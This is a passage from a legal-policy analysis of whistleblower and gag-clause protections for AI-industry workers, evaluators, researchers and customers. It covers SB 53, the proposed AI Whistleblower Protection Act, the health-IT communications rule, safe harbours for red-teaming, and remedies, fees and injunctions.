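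No override can make a developer rehire a firm that embarrassed it. An evaluator can protect itself a little by negotiating rights at the start to report serious dangers to the government immediately, publish after a fixed period, and correct public misstatements about its work. A firm with few clients may lack the bargaining power to get these rights. If a statute put them in every evaluation contract, firms would not have to risk being denied access for requesting them.

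### Independent researchers

An independent researcher may never sign an NDA, but she accepts the terms of service when she opens an account, and testing whether the model will do something it shouldn't can breach those terms. OpenAI's 2024 terms of use, for example, forbade users to bypass "any protective measures or safety mitigations", which a researcher must try to do to find out whether those measures work.

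Sayidali and colleagues note that invited red-teamers can also lose their access through terms of service or account suspensions, and that researchers who test models on their own initiative also risk a lawsuit. They accept that breaking the terms can be a fair reason to cut someone off, but they worry that a developer can overlook a breach until a researcher finds something inconvenient. They criticise the bills in Congress for covering only people a company pays, even though the SEC's whistleblower programme has rewarded outsiders for years.

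The House draft would at least give the researcher a confidential channel, open to any member of the public, for reporting critical safety incidents, which include "a failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures". A researcher who got past a model's safeguards could plausibly claim to have found such a failure. However, the director would have to review developers' reports but could choose whether to review hers. The channel would not override her terms of service, and the developer could still close her account if it guessed that she had made the report.

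A gag-clause law alone would not solve her problem. It might free her to publish her findings, but she also needs permission to do the research and an account to do it with. Researchers have therefore proposed safe harbours, which are promises or laws that shield people who follow certain rules.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a 2024 paper by Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues, proposed two commitments for AI companies, one legal and one technical. Under the legal commitment, a company would promise not to sue people for good-faith safety research that follows accepted rules for disclosing faults. Under the technical commitment, it would protect them from losing their accounts, for instance by having independent reviewers vet researchers or hear their appeals. The technical commitment matters at least as much, because lawsuits against researchers are rare and expensive,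 while a company can suspend an account in seconds without explaining why.

The Department of Justice already has a policy of this kind for computer security, which since 2022 has told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the main federal hacking law over good-faith security research. Private companies can still bring their own civil claims. The policy also concerns security flaws, and a model that readily explains how to make a toxin may not have one in the usual sense.

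A statute could fill these gaps by barring both lawsuits and suspensions over tests that meet certain conditions. It might require a researcher to use her own account, leave other users' data alone, stop once she has shown that the fault exists, and tell the developer before telling the public. But someone who wants to make a toxin can also claim to be a researcher. Registration with a university or another independent body before testing would help to distinguish real researchers, though it would also exclude some capable amateurs. The statute could reasonably let a developer pause an account while it checks, if the developer had to promptly restore access for a researcher who had followed the rules.

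### Business customers

Suppose a hospital licenses a general-purpose model to summarise patients' records. Its doctors notice that the summaries sometimes leave out drug allergies. The contract with the developer treats information about the service's performance as confidential. The hospital wants to warn a regulator and other hospitals that may be using the same model without having noticed the problem.

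A nurse at the hospital would have more protection than the hospital itself. The AWPA covers dangers from the "use" of AI and applies to employers in any industry, so the hospital could not punish her for telling a regulator that it had ignored the missing allergies. The hospital might argue that the bill doesn't cover the tool, because its definition of an "artificial system" excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors. The House draft omits that exclusion. Neither text would protect the nurse if she reported the fault only to the developer.

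The most useful bill for the hospital as an organisation is the *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025*, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives by Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat. It regulates algorithms that affect important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing, credit and health care. Under section 202, the contract between a developer and a business that uses its algorithm may not stop either from "raising concerns to any relevant enforcement agency" about the other.

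This short provision protects a firm rather than a worker. It covers "concerns", so the hospital would not have to show that the developer had broken a law. It also sets a condition for offering the algorithm, which puts the burden on the developer that writes the contract.

The bill would also help the hospital find out whether its concern was justified. On reasonable request, the developer would have to provide a report of its evaluation of the algorithm. It would also have to either cooperate with a reasonable assessment by the hospital or the hospital's chosen auditor, or arrange an independent one. Many business customers can't investigate a fault properly today because they can see only the model's output.

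Section 204 protects a broader group of people than the AWPA does. It bars developers and their business customers from retaliating against any "individual" for raising a concern or reporting a violation, and it defines an individual as any natural person in the United States. The red-teamer, the data worker and the independent researcher could all qualify without showing that anyone employed them. The researcher could also argue that suspending her account was retaliation.

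The bill is narrower in what it covers. A model that can help build a weapon would probably not be a "covered algorithm" if nobody uses it to make decisions about jobs, loans or medical treatment. The contract rule would also let the hospital contact an enforcement agency but not warn other hospitals. The bill has not become law.

### The ban on gag clauses in health record software

Congress has already dealt with gag clauses between businesses in electronic health record software. After 2009, the federal government paid to move hospitals from paper to electronic records. Politico's *Doctors barred from discussing safety glitches in US-funded software* (2015) put the cost to taxpayers at $30 billion and reported that most doctors could not discuss the systems' specific failings.

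Firmware Security's *Hospitals barred from warning of embedded device flaws* reports that Politico used public records requests to obtain 11 contracts from hospitals and health systems in New York City, California and Florida. The contracts involved six of the largest vendors, and ten of the contracts protected potentially large amounts of information from disclosure. Healthcare Dive notes that the Institute of Medicine had warned about such clauses in 2011 because they left gaps in knowledge of risks to patients.

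Becker's Hospital Review's *Investigation reveals 'gag clauses' built into Epic, Cerner, Allscripts EHR contracts* reports that vendors told Politico they rarely invoked the restrictions, which they said targeted only breaches of intellectual property. RealClearHealth's *Overcoming Contractual Barriers To EHR Research* (2015) calls Politico's story misleading. It reports that lawyers who had negotiated hundreds of these contracts said they had never seen a clause against criticising the software. Users got into trouble only when their criticism broke the terms on confidentiality or intellectual property.

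That may accurately describe the contracts, but it is a weak defence, because copyright can just as effectively stop a doctor from showing colleagues a confusing screen. In a survey reported in *Assessing the Status Quo of EHR Accessibility, Usability, and Knowledge Dissemination*, 63% of respondents said they had no right to publish screenshots of their record system for research, and only 21% said they could do so without special permission.

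Congress responded with the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and the federal health technology office, ONC, proposed detailed rules in 2019. WBUR (2019) reported that there was still no official count of the clauses and that ONC was asking the public how common they were. The final rule followed in 2020, nine years after the Institute of Medicine's warning.

The eCFR's *§ 170.403 Communications* forbids a vendor to restrict communication about six subjects, including the software's security and usability, users' experiences with it, and the way someone has used it. The ban covers "any practice" that restricts communication as well as contract terms, so a vendor could violate it by threatening to cut off a hospital for discussing these subjects.

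Some communications have unqualified protection. A vendor may not stop "any person or entity" from telling a government agency about a hazard or a cybersecurity threat connected with the six subjects, even if the report reveals confidential information or intellectual property. Hazard reports to accreditation bodies and patient safety organisations have the same protection. Most whistleblower laws lack the words "or entity", which extend the protection to the hospital as well as the nurse.

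For other communications, such as a journal article or a conference talk, the vendor may impose restrictions in five areas: its own employees and contractors, parts of the software that users don't see, intellectual property, screenshots and videos, and testing before release. A restriction that protects intellectual property must be no broader than necessary and must not block fair use.

If Congress applied the same rule to AI models, it would treat some typical disclosures as follows.

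| Disclosure | Could the AI developer forbid it? |
|---|---|
| A hospital tells a government agency that summaries omit allergies. | No, even if the report includes confidential details |
| The hospital warns other hospitals about the omissions. | Generally no, though it could limit what the hospital reveals about the model's inner workings |
| The hospital publishes screenshots of the faulty summaries. | No, but it could limit their number and forbid alterations other than notes and resizing |
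| An evaluation firm publishes a failed test before the model's release. | Yes |
| The firm publishes the same result after release. | Only if another exception applies |
| The firm tells a government agency before release that the model is unsafe. | No |
| The developer's own red-teamer tells a newspaper about a hazard. | Yes |
| The red-teamer tells a government agency about the hazard. | No |

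Legislators would need to add dangerous capabilities to the list of subjects, since a model's ability to help make a weapon is not obviously a matter of usability or security. They would also need a different sanction, because a health software vendor that breaks the rule risks losing its federal certification, and general-purpose AI models have no such certification.

The existing rule covers some AI, but ONC's *The Communications Condition of Certification* (2022) explains that the rule applies only to developers' practices involving certified health software. A hospital whose certified record system has a built-in AI assistant can probably discuss the assistant's mistakes. If the hospital bought a similar assistant from a company that sells no certified software, the rule would not protect the hospital.

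The rule's treatment of old contracts is also a useful model. Vendors may not enforce a forbidden clause, and must remove it when they next renew or amend the contract. Until then, they must tell affected customers every year that they will not enforce it. For example, the software company ModMed's *Communication Condition of Certification Notice* lists the six subjects and says the company cannot restrict communications about them except as the rule allows. Google's promise not to enforce its old ban on criticism would be worth more if the law made Google repeat it in writing to each person who had signed.

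There is little evidence that the ban changed anyone's behaviour. The American Medical Association's *Can physicians openly discuss EHR issues?* (2025) describes a 2023 study of journal articles on the usability and safety of record systems. Screenshots appeared in 7.6% of the articles before the ban and 7.5% afterwards, although the share that would have benefited from them nearly doubled. The association wants health systems, vendors and journal editors to tell people about their rights.

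The study measured only screenshots in journals, so it doesn't show whether more people reported hazards to agencies, where the rule is strongest. Researchers may also have started some of the articles before the ban. But people may not know their rights, as in the lease experiments. Vendors must send their notices to customers, and a hospital's legal department may never pass them on to the doctor writing the article.

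A recent round of deregulation left this rule in place. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a final rule published in October, revised five other conditions for software developers but not this one. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that the final rule also ended the requirement for AI "model cards", which tell hospitals how a clinical tool works. Hospitals may now learn less from vendors about the AI they use, so they have more need to hear from one another.

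### Federal contracts and consumer reviews

The federal government also restricts gag clauses through its contracts. Most companies that sell to it must accept a clause from the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), its purchasing rulebook. According to SamSearch's *FAR 52.203-19*, the clause bars contractors from using confidentiality agreements to stop employees or subcontractors from reporting waste, fraud or abuse to federal investigators, such as an inspector general. Contractors must also tell current employees and subcontractors that conflicting terms in older agreements no longer apply.

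The clause, *Prohibition on Requiring Certain Internal Confidentiality Agreements or Statements* (2017), covers any written statement about keeping the contractor's information secret. It exempts agreements that arise from civil litigation and those a federal agency asks people to sign. A contractor must pass the same terms on to its subcontractors, and the government may not spend money on the contract if it finds the contractor has not complied, according to FindLaw's text of the clause.

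Extending the terms to subcontractors would suit the AI industry well. If an AI developer sold a model to the Pentagon and hired an evaluation firm to test it for that contract, the firm's NDA could not stop it from reporting suspected fraud. The same rule would apply to the firm's agreements with any freelancers it hired. Data workers would benefit most, because their rights would no longer depend on whether the developer or a supplier paid them.

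But a dangerous model is not in itself waste, fraud or abuse. The evaluation firm could report that the developer had lied to the Pentagon about completing a safety test, but perhaps not that the model had failed one. An AI version of the clause would need to protect reports of serious dangers to public safety as well. It should also cover everyone who works on the model, because a developer that tests a model for the commercial market and later sells it to the government might say that its evaluators were never subcontractors. Companies that sell nothing to the government could still use any confidentiality terms they liked.

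The wording of the current clause may change soon. In June 2026 the council that writes the FAR proposed revisions to Part 3, which tells agencies when to use the clause, according to the Coalition for Government Procurement's *Friday Flash 06/26/2026* (2026). But the ban on spending comes from annual spending laws, so it should last as long as Congress keeps renewing it.

The Consumer Review Fairness Act already gives consumers a protection that business customers lack. It voids standard-form terms that restrict honest reviews or an individual's "performance assessment" of a product. A company therefore can't use its standard terms to stop a paying user from publishing an account of how its chatbot behaved. This could help an independent researcher who tests a model through an ordinary personal account. But the Act doesn't give her a right to test the model, so the company could still object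 to how she got her results. The Act also doesn't stop the company from protecting its trade secrets.

The Act protects individuals who had no real opportunity to negotiate. A small clinic that accepts an AI company's standard terms is in much the same position as a consumer, but the Act doesn't cover the clinic because it is a business. Congress could extend the Act to every customer that accepts standard terms for an AI service. Large companies that negotiate their own contracts would need a separate rule, since they can agree to stay silent about a fault in exchange for a discount, leaving other customers unaware of it.

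### What vendors fear from outside disclosures

AI companies can reasonably object that some disclosures would make their models more dangerous. If a researcher publishes a method for getting past a model's safeguards, criminals can use it until the company finds a fix. An evaluation firm with early access may also hold information that would help someone steal the model.

These are good reasons to control when and how people disclose a fault, but they don't justify stopping a confidential report to a government agency. The health software rule gives cybersecurity reports unqualified protection only when they go to an agency. A law could give the developer a fixed period to fix a fault before anyone publishes it. The period has to end even if the developer hasn't finished, or a developer could keep a fault secret indefinitely by never fixing it. The House draft lets developers impose reasonable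 security measures on auditors, which protects the model without restricting the auditors' conclusions.

Vendors also worry about trade secrets. An evaluator may learn how a developer trained an unreleased model, and a customer may see technical details that a rival would pay for. The health rule addresses this by distinguishing what users experience from what they don't see. A hospital can say that a model omits allergies without revealing how the developer trained it. The distinction works less well for evaluators, whose most important findings may concern a model's hidden reasoning or a safeguard that users never see. Under the health rule's approach, evaluators could still take such findings to an agency but might not be able to publish them.

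A third worry is that outsiders will publish bad tests. A customer may set up the model incorrectly, a researcher may test an old version, and a competitor may pick the questions that make a rival look worst. A misleading result can cost a company sales before anyone corrects it.

Vendors can answer such tests in public, and they usually know more about the model than the person who tested it. They can also sue over false statements that damage their reputation. A law could require testers to state which version and settings they used, and give the developer time to comment before publication. These requirements would be fairer than a right of approval, which would let the developer block accurate tests along with bad ones and leave customers to rely on the developer's own results.

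## What can a worker recover after retaliation, and who pays the lawyers?

Even when the law clearly protects a disclosure, the worker may have to go to court to use that protection. In American courts, each side normally pays its own lawyers, whoever wins. Many whistleblower statutes instead use one-way fee shifting, which lets a winning worker recover her legal fees from the employer but ordinarily doesn't let a winning employer do the same. How much this helps her depends partly on whether she is suing or being sued.

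### When the company sues first

Suppose the engineer is a covered employee under SB 53 and reports the failed safety test to California's Attorney General. If the company sues her for breaking her NDA, she can plead the override as a defence, because SB 53 bars the company from enforcing the NDA against this report. If the company fires her, she can sue for retaliation. One dispute can include both claims, as when Charles Erhart sued his employer, a bank, for retaliation and the bank sued him for breach of contract.

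Under FindLaw's text of SB 53, a court may order the company to pay the legal fees of a "plaintiff" who wins a suit over a violation. An engineer who only defends herself against the company's claim is not a plaintiff, so she could defeat the claim completely and still have to pay her own lawyers, unless her contract or another law awards fees to the winner.

She can improve her position by making a claim of her own, that the lawsuit violates SB 53 because it is an attempt to enforce the NDA. She would be the plaintiff on that claim, and if she won, the judge could award her legal fees, but might first have to separate the hours her lawyers spent on it from those they spent on her defence.

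California's anti-SLAPP law may let a worker quickly end a company's lawsuit over her report to the government. If she gets the claim dismissed under that law, the company must pay her legal fees. To avoid dismissal, the company would have to show that its claim had some legal merit, which would be hard if SB 53 plainly protected the report.

The AWPA would do less for a worker defending against a company's contract claim. To recover anything under the Act, she would have to win her own retaliation complaint, which she must file with the Department of Labor. She could take it to federal court only if the department had not issued a final decision within 180 days. Meanwhile, the company's claim could proceed in state court or arbitration, and she would have to keep paying her lawyers.

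| What happens | Her legal fees under SB 53 | Her legal fees under the AWPA |
|---|---|---|
| The company sues, and she wins using only the override as a defence | She pays, unless another law or the contract helps | She pays, unless another law or the contract helps |
| The company sues, and she proves that the lawsuit was itself unlawful | The company may have to pay | The company must pay, if she wins a retaliation complaint |
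| The company fires her, and she wins | The company may have to pay | The company must pay |
| The company fires her, and she loses | She pays | She pays |

A legislature could close the gap in the first row by awarding fees to any worker who wins because the law protected her disclosure, whichever side started the case.

### Proving why the company fired her

A company accused of retaliation will usually say it had another reason for the dismissal. SB 53 deals with this in two steps. The engineer must first show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the decision, though it need not have been the main reason. An email in which her manager complained about her call to the Attorney General would probably be enough.

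The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. This is much higher than the usual civil standard of "more likely than not". Suppose the engineer had also broken a rule by copying files to a personal drive, and the jury thinks there is a 60% chance that the company would have fired her for that alone. That would be enough under the usual standard but not under SB 53. The company would need stronger evidence, such as records showing that it had fired other people for copying similar files.

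The provision describes the contributing factor as an activity "proscribed", or forbidden, by the section, but legislators surely meant the protected report. A court should easily recognize this drafting error because the same sentence ends by referring to "activities protected by this section".

For complaints to the Department of Labor, the AWPA adopts the burdens of proof in 49 U.S.C. § 42121(b), a statute that protects airline workers. They follow the same two steps. Sarbanes-Oxley, the corporate fraud law on which much of the bill is modelled, repeats these burdens for cases that move to federal court, but the U.S. Senate text does not. A judge might well apply them anyway, since the lawsuit continues the same complaint. But the company could argue that the omission leaves the engineer with the harder task of proving that it would not have fired her without the report. Adding a sentence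 to the bill that applies the burdens in court would prevent that argument.

*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) also proposes that if an employer punished someone within 90 days of a protected report, a court would presume that the report was the reason, and the employer would have to prove otherwise. The idea comes from SB 497, another California law. SB 53's own section has no such presumption.

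A presumption would help workers whose managers put nothing in writing. Someone who expects to lose her job might make a report to protect herself, but she would still need to reasonably believe what she reported, and the company could produce evidence that it had already decided to dismiss her.

### Reinstatement, back pay and damages

The AWPA has a fuller list of remedies than SB 53, which mostly relies on the rest of California law.

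| Remedy | SB 53's whistleblower section | AWPA |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the job back | Not listed | Required, with the same seniority |
| Back pay | No special amount | Twice the pay owed, with interest |
| Other losses | Left to other California law | Compensatory damages |
| Legal fees | A court may award them | The employer must pay them |
| Protection from forced arbitration | None | Yes |

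A Californian may still have remedies where the SB 53 column has gaps, because SB 53's remedies add to those in other state laws. The Institute for Law & AI expects a worker who wins a retaliation suit to receive damages, and she can also ask for a temporary court order while the case continues. But she would have to establish her right to each remedy under laws that weren't written with AI companies in mind.

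Under SB 53, a judge "is authorized" to award attorney's fees to a whistleblower who wins, while the AWPA requires it (relief "shall include" fees). Many judges would award fees under either wording, but a lawyer deciding whether to take an uncertain case would still prefer the AWPA because it guarantees her fees if she wins.

Back pay is usually the pay a worker lost minus what she earned elsewhere. An engineer who finds another well-paid job within a month may have almost no back pay to double, even if the dismissal ended her work on safety. Reinstatement could matter more to her because her shares might continue to vest. But she may not want to work for the managers who fired her, and they may find other ways to make her leave.

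Money is also a poor substitute for the right to stay in the country. Gitau and colleagues note that many AI workers hold visas that depend on their employer. They want Congress to treat the withdrawal of a visa petition as retaliation and to let affected workers stay and work for up to two years, renewable while the complaint is pending. A worker would qualify after a credible showing of retaliation, because if she had to win her case first, she might have to leave the country before it ended.

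The whistleblower section of the House's draft Great American AI Act offers much the same remedies as the AWPA, including double back pay, according to Rep. Trahan's office.

#### A deadline that may be shorter than it looks

The AWPA appears to give workers plenty of time to sue. A worker may not sue more than six years after the retaliation or more than three years after she learned the relevant facts, with an absolute limit of ten years. Gitau and colleagues read this as giving her until the later of the first two deadlines. The wording could also mean the earlier one, but their reading is probably right because the ten-year limit would otherwise never matter.

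More seriously, a worker cannot sue without first complaining to the Department of Labor. The airline statute gives workers only 90 days to complain, and the AWPA adopts its "rules and procedures" without setting a different deadline. An engineer who waited four months, believing she had years, might lose her claim.

### What changes when a claim goes to arbitration

SB 53 does not stop a company from sending a retaliation claim to private arbitration. An arbitrator should normally apply the same burden of proof as a court and can usually award attorney's fees. Arbitration can also be quicker and cheaper than a trial. But courts rarely overturn an arbitrator's legal mistakes, so if the arbitrator misunderstood the company's burden, the engineer would probably have to accept the result.

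A worker's victory in arbitration also does little to help the next worker. SB 53 leaves some basic questions open, including who counts as a covered employee. A published court decision could answer that question for a whole company, but if ten employees win on it in confidential arbitrations, an eleventh may not know that anyone has raised it.

California cannot easily solve this itself, because the Federal Arbitration Act limits what states may do. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit relied on federal preemption to strike down a California law against making arbitration a condition of employment. Congress can make an exception to its own statute, and the AWPA would do so for retaliation claims. It expressly covers agreements that require arbitration "prior to seeking relief". Its general ban on waivers should also cover agreements that replace court entirely, since those take away even more of the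 worker's rights.

### An invented example

The following figures are invented. The company fires the engineer after her report, and she loses $600,000 in pay. A trial would cost her $400,000, and she has a 40% chance of winning. The expected result is the average she would get if she brought the same case many times.

If each side pays its own costs, she gains $200,000 when she wins and loses $400,000 when she doesn't. Her expected loss is $160,000 (0.6 × $400,000 − 0.4 × $200,000). A sensible person would probably not sue, even though she may well be right about why the company fired her.

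| Rule | If she wins | If she loses | Expected result | Chance of winning needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each side pays its own costs | +$200,000 | −$400,000 | −$160,000 | 67% |
| One-way fee shifting | +$600,000 | −$400,000 | $0 | 40% |
| One-way fee shifting and double back pay | +$1,200,000 | −$400,000 | +$240,000 | 25% |
| Loser pays both sides, if the company also spends $400,000 | +$600,000 | −$800,000 | −$240,000 | 57% |

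The last row shows why whistleblower laws shift fees in only one direction. If the loser had to pay both sides' costs, the engineer would do worse on average than if each side paid its own, and the company could frighten her by hiring more expensive lawyers.

Even when the expected result is zero, she has a 60% chance of losing $400,000, and few people would take that risk with their own savings. The expected result in the third row is positive, but she would still need either the money to pay for the case or a lawyer willing to wait for payment.

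Fee shifting matters more to lower-paid workers. Suppose a data worker has lost $60,000 and faces the same legal costs and chance of winning as the engineer. Fee shifting would improve either worker's expected result by $160,000, while doubling back pay would add only $24,000 to the data worker's. Even with both, she would lose $192,000 on average.

### Do lost shares count as retaliation?

Suppose the company also threatens to cancel $2 million of the engineer's shares, about what Daniel Kokotajlo stood to lose at OpenAI. The AWPA forbids an employer to "threaten" a worker or to discriminate against her in the terms of "employment or post-employment". Cancelling shares she has already earned, in retaliation for a protected report, seems to fit those words well, even if she has left the company.

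The company could argue that it was only applying a forfeiture clause to someone who had broken her contract. That would be a poor defence if her only breach was the protected report. The company could also argue that the shares fall under a separate agreement with investors and are not a term of her employment. That argument is more plausible for shares she bought than for shares she received as pay.

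Exclusion from a tender offer would be harder to challenge. If the company had discretion over who could sell, she would have to prove that it normally invited former employees and left her out because of the report. She would still own the shares, so a judge would also have to decide how much the missed sale had cost her.

A court that finds the company retaliated must still decide what the shares were worth and which remedy covers them. Sayidali and colleagues warn that a court might consider the value of a private company's equity too speculative. A recent tender offer would help by giving the court an actual price.

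Gitau and colleagues think a worker could probably recover vested shares under the AWPA but consider the law on unvested equity unsettled. They cite *Shah v. Skillz Inc.*, in which a California appeals court held that stock options were not "wages". That ruling would not bind a federal judge interpreting "back pay" in the AWPA, but a company would certainly cite it. According to pay data that Gitau and colleagues cite, median pay for engineers at Anthropic is about $557,000 a year, 44–57% of it in equity. If back pay meant only salary, doubling it might do little more than replace what the worker had lost.

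The classification would make a large difference in the invented example. The table assumes that the company fires the engineer and cancels her shares, that she sues under the AWPA, and that her costs and chance of winning stay the same.

| How the court treats the $2 million | Expected gain from suing | Expected position compared with never reporting |
|---|---|---|
| She cannot recover it | $240,000 | −$2,360,000 |
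| She recovers it once, as compensatory damages | $1,040,000 | −$1,560,000 |
| She recovers double, as back pay | $1,840,000 | −$760,000 |

The last column also includes the $600,000 in lost pay. In every row, it makes sense for her to sue once the company has retaliated, but she would have been better off financially if she had stayed silent, so even a generous remedy may not make it safe to speak. The expected loss from speaking would be smaller if retaliation were less likely.

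If the company never carried out the threat, she might have a retaliation claim but almost nothing to recover, because she would have lost no pay or shares. The AWPA would still require the company to pay her legal fees if she won, which might be enough to persuade a lawyer to take the case.

Gitau and colleagues would add equity to the AWPA's definition of back pay, so that a court would double the equity a worker is owed. The bill also needs the explicit ban on cancelling shares that Sayidali and colleagues want, because the definition would only determine how much a company owes once it has been found to have broken the law, and the ban would make the cancellation itself a violation.

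Larger awards would also give companies more reason to obey. Gitau and colleagues observe that a $600,000 payout hardly matters to a company that spends $6 billion a year on stock compensation. They propose a separate penalty of up to 1% of worldwide annual revenue for each violation, which would be $50 million for a company with $5 billion in revenue. The worker would not receive this money, but the threat of the penalty might deter the company from retaliating against her. A maximum that large would need clear rules for setting the amount, since a violation could range from one manager's bad decision to a policy of punishing everyone who reports.

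### How real claims end

There is no public record of how AI retaliation claims under SB 53 turn out, and the AWPA is not law. The closest evidence comes from older statutes. The percentages below are based on the results OSHA published for complaints it handled in fiscal years 2018 to 2023. A merit finding means OSHA found reasonable cause to believe the employer had retaliated.

| Law | Results | Merit finding | Settled | Dismissed | Moved to court | Withdrawn |
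|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline workers, the AWPA's model for complaints | 484 | 3% | 17% | 68% | 0% | 12% |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, on corporate fraud | 803 | 1% | 19% | 58% | 11% | 10% |
| Railroad workers, including reports of hazards | 1,318 | 2% | 13% | 68% | 9% | 9% |
| All laws OSHA handled | 19,003 | 1% | 24% | 57% | 2% | 16% |

Merit findings are very rare, and workers who recover anything usually do so through a settlement. GAO follows OSHA in counting settlements as positive outcomes, but the counts do not show whether a worker got her job back or only a small payment. They also leave out complaints that OSHA screened out before investigating. In fiscal 2025, OSHA received 14,125 complaints and opened cases on 3,352, although some of the others belonged with different agencies.

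These figures don't measure how often workers win in court. The workers who moved their cases to court may have had stronger claims or better lawyers than average. A dismissal doesn't prove that the employer behaved well. Gitau and colleagues report that the Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 Sarbanes-Oxley cases, many because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary of a public company. Congress later amended the law to cover those workers. A narrow reading of "covered employee" could defeat good claims under SB 53 in the same way.

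The quality of investigations is another reason for caution. The Department of Labor's Office of Inspector General (2021) audited the OSHA region that includes California and found that 96% of sampled investigations lacked at least one essential element and 88% exceeded their legal deadlines, by an average of 634 days.

OSHA has become faster since then, though the available figures measure different things. In early 2020 it took an average of 279 days to close an investigation, up from 238 in a 2015 audit, according to Law360's *Key OSHA Virus Whistleblower Insights From Watchdog Audit*. OSHA reported in its 2027 budget request that the average age of its open investigations fell from 187 days in fiscal 2024 to 151 in fiscal 2025. Those investigations were unfinished, so the average time to close one is probably longer.

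The same budget request would move enforcement of 24 of OSHA's 25 whistleblower laws to a new Office of Civil Rights, leaving OSHA only the workplace-safety statute, and would cut OSHA's whistleblower staff from 114 to 76. The AWPA assigns complaints to the Secretary of Labor, so the new office might handle them. If that office started with a backlog, workers' right to go to court after 180 days would matter more.

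If about 20% of workers won, roughly the share of Sarbanes-Oxley complaints that ended in a settlement or merit finding, the engineer in the invented example would have an expected loss of $80,000, even with fee shifting and double back pay. That figure overstates the likely loss, because most people spend far less than $400,000 before OSHA decides and can give up if the early signs are bad. But the Sarbanes-Oxley share suggests that the example's 40% chance of winning may be optimistic for an ordinary complaint.

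### Does fee shifting attract lawyers or weak claims?

There is good reason to think legal costs keep people from coming forward. Some specialists GAO interviewed said fear of an expensive legal battle may stop people from making disclosures. But those interviews do not show whether fee shifting solves the problem, and there is little direct evidence on whether it does.

Fee shifting is most likely to help by encouraging lawyers to take cases for no fee unless the worker wins. A lawyer who put $400,000 of work into the engineer's case, and would receive exactly that amount for a win, could expect to earn $160,000 at a 40% chance of success. She would need a share of the engineer's award as well, or a much stronger case. So fee shifting alone may not persuade lawyers to take risky claims, particularly from low-paid workers who have little back pay to share.

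The same arithmetic limits the number of weak claims. A lawyer who took cases with a 10% chance of winning would soon go out of business. Sarbanes-Oxley entitles winning workers to legal fees, yet OSHA opened only about 114 cases a year under the law between 2018 and 2023, across all the companies it covers. OSHA dismissed 58% of the cases it decided or otherwise closed, close to the 54% under the workplace-safety law, which gives workers no right to bring their own lawsuit. This is only weak evidence, because the two laws cover different people and problems, but it doesn't suggest that workers are filing large numbers of bad claims.

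People can file weak complaints without lawyers. GAO reports that two people sent the SEC more than 14,000 tips in fiscal 2024. Sending a tip costs almost nothing and may earn an award. But a person filing a retaliation complaint must have worked for the employer, suffered some harm and given her name.

Under the airline statute, the Department of Labor can order a worker to pay up to $1,000 of the employer's legal fees if her complaint is frivolous or she filed it in bad faith. The AWPA would probably adopt this rule along with the rest of the statute's procedure. The payment would not come close to covering an AI company's costs. A much larger amount might discourage more baseless complaints, but it would also frighten workers with honest claims, who cannot be sure how an official will judge them.

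## How quickly can a court step in?

A case can take years to reach trial, and a safety warning may lose its value in weeks. If the engineer's company plans to release the model at the end of the month, a judgment in her favour next year will come too late to affect it. If she is dismissed, she also loses her salary and, usually on the same day, her access to the test results and to colleagues who could confirm them.

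She therefore needs an interim injunction, a temporary court order made before trial. It could require the company to take her back, or stop it from enforcing her NDA so that she can speak before a final ruling on whether the NDA binds her.

### Why dismissed workers usually fail

American judges can act within days by issuing a temporary restraining order. In a dispute over federal layoffs, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) explained that such an order preserves the status quo and prevents irreparable harm until a hearing on a preliminary injunction. A preliminary injunction usually lasts until the case ends.

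The ordinary federal test comes from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, a 2008 Supreme Court case about naval sonar. The person asking for the injunction must show four things:

- She is likely to win the case.
- She is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order.
- The balance of hardships favours her.
- The order would serve the public interest.

Federal courts in California will accept a weaker case on the first point if it raises serious questions and the hardships fall much more heavily on her.

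Dismissed workers usually cannot show irreparable harm, which roughly means harm that money cannot repair later. A court can award lost wages after a trial, so judges usually treat losing a job as reparable, even for someone who cannot pay her rent in the meantime.

A recent case against Meta shows how quickly a request for emergency relief can fail. According to the law firm Carlton Fields, 26 employees sued on 13 July 2026 over a mass layoff, alleging that Meta's AI tools had disproportionately selected people who were disabled or on protected leave. Four days later, Judge William Orrick refused a temporary restraining order. He wrote that he was not "downplaying the serious consequences of being laid off" but did not find irreparable harm, MLex's *US judge denies temporary restraining order for laid off Meta employees* (2026) reports. The merits would go to private arbitration, according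 to Reuters journalist Wiessner. Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination* reports that the judge left open the possibility of a preliminary injunction on fuller evidence.

A whistleblower could point to harms that the employees, who alleged discrimination, could not. She could argue that her dismissal frightens colleagues who know about the same danger, or that nobody else with her access will check the model before its release. She would find it easier to get an order against her NDA than to get her job back, because no later payment can restore the chance to warn people before a release.

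A specific statute also helps a court step in quickly. In November 2025 Congress paused federal layoffs and ordered agencies to reinstate people they had laid off during a government shutdown. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California then granted unions an injunction against further layoffs in its *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction and Enjoining Reductions in Force*.

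### SB 53's injunction rule

SB 53 gives covered employees an easier test. Section 1107.1(h), as FindLaw reproduces it, lets an employee petition a superior court, California's ordinary trial court, for temporary relief once she has started a lawsuit or administrative proceeding under the section. She can file in any county where the violation allegedly occurred or where "the person", presumably the company, resides or does business. After she serves notice of the petition, the court can grant whatever temporary relief it considers "just and proper".

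The judge must consider both the violation's direct harm and its chilling effect on other covered employees. The chilling effect could matter a great deal in a safety team of a dozen people, who will all know why their colleague is gone.

Subdivision (h) also provides that appropriate relief "shall be issued" if the employee shows "reasonable cause" to believe that a violation has occurred. It doesn't mention irreparable harm. Because enforcing a forbidden gag clause is a violation, she should be able to use the same procedure to stop the company from suing or threatening her over her NDA.

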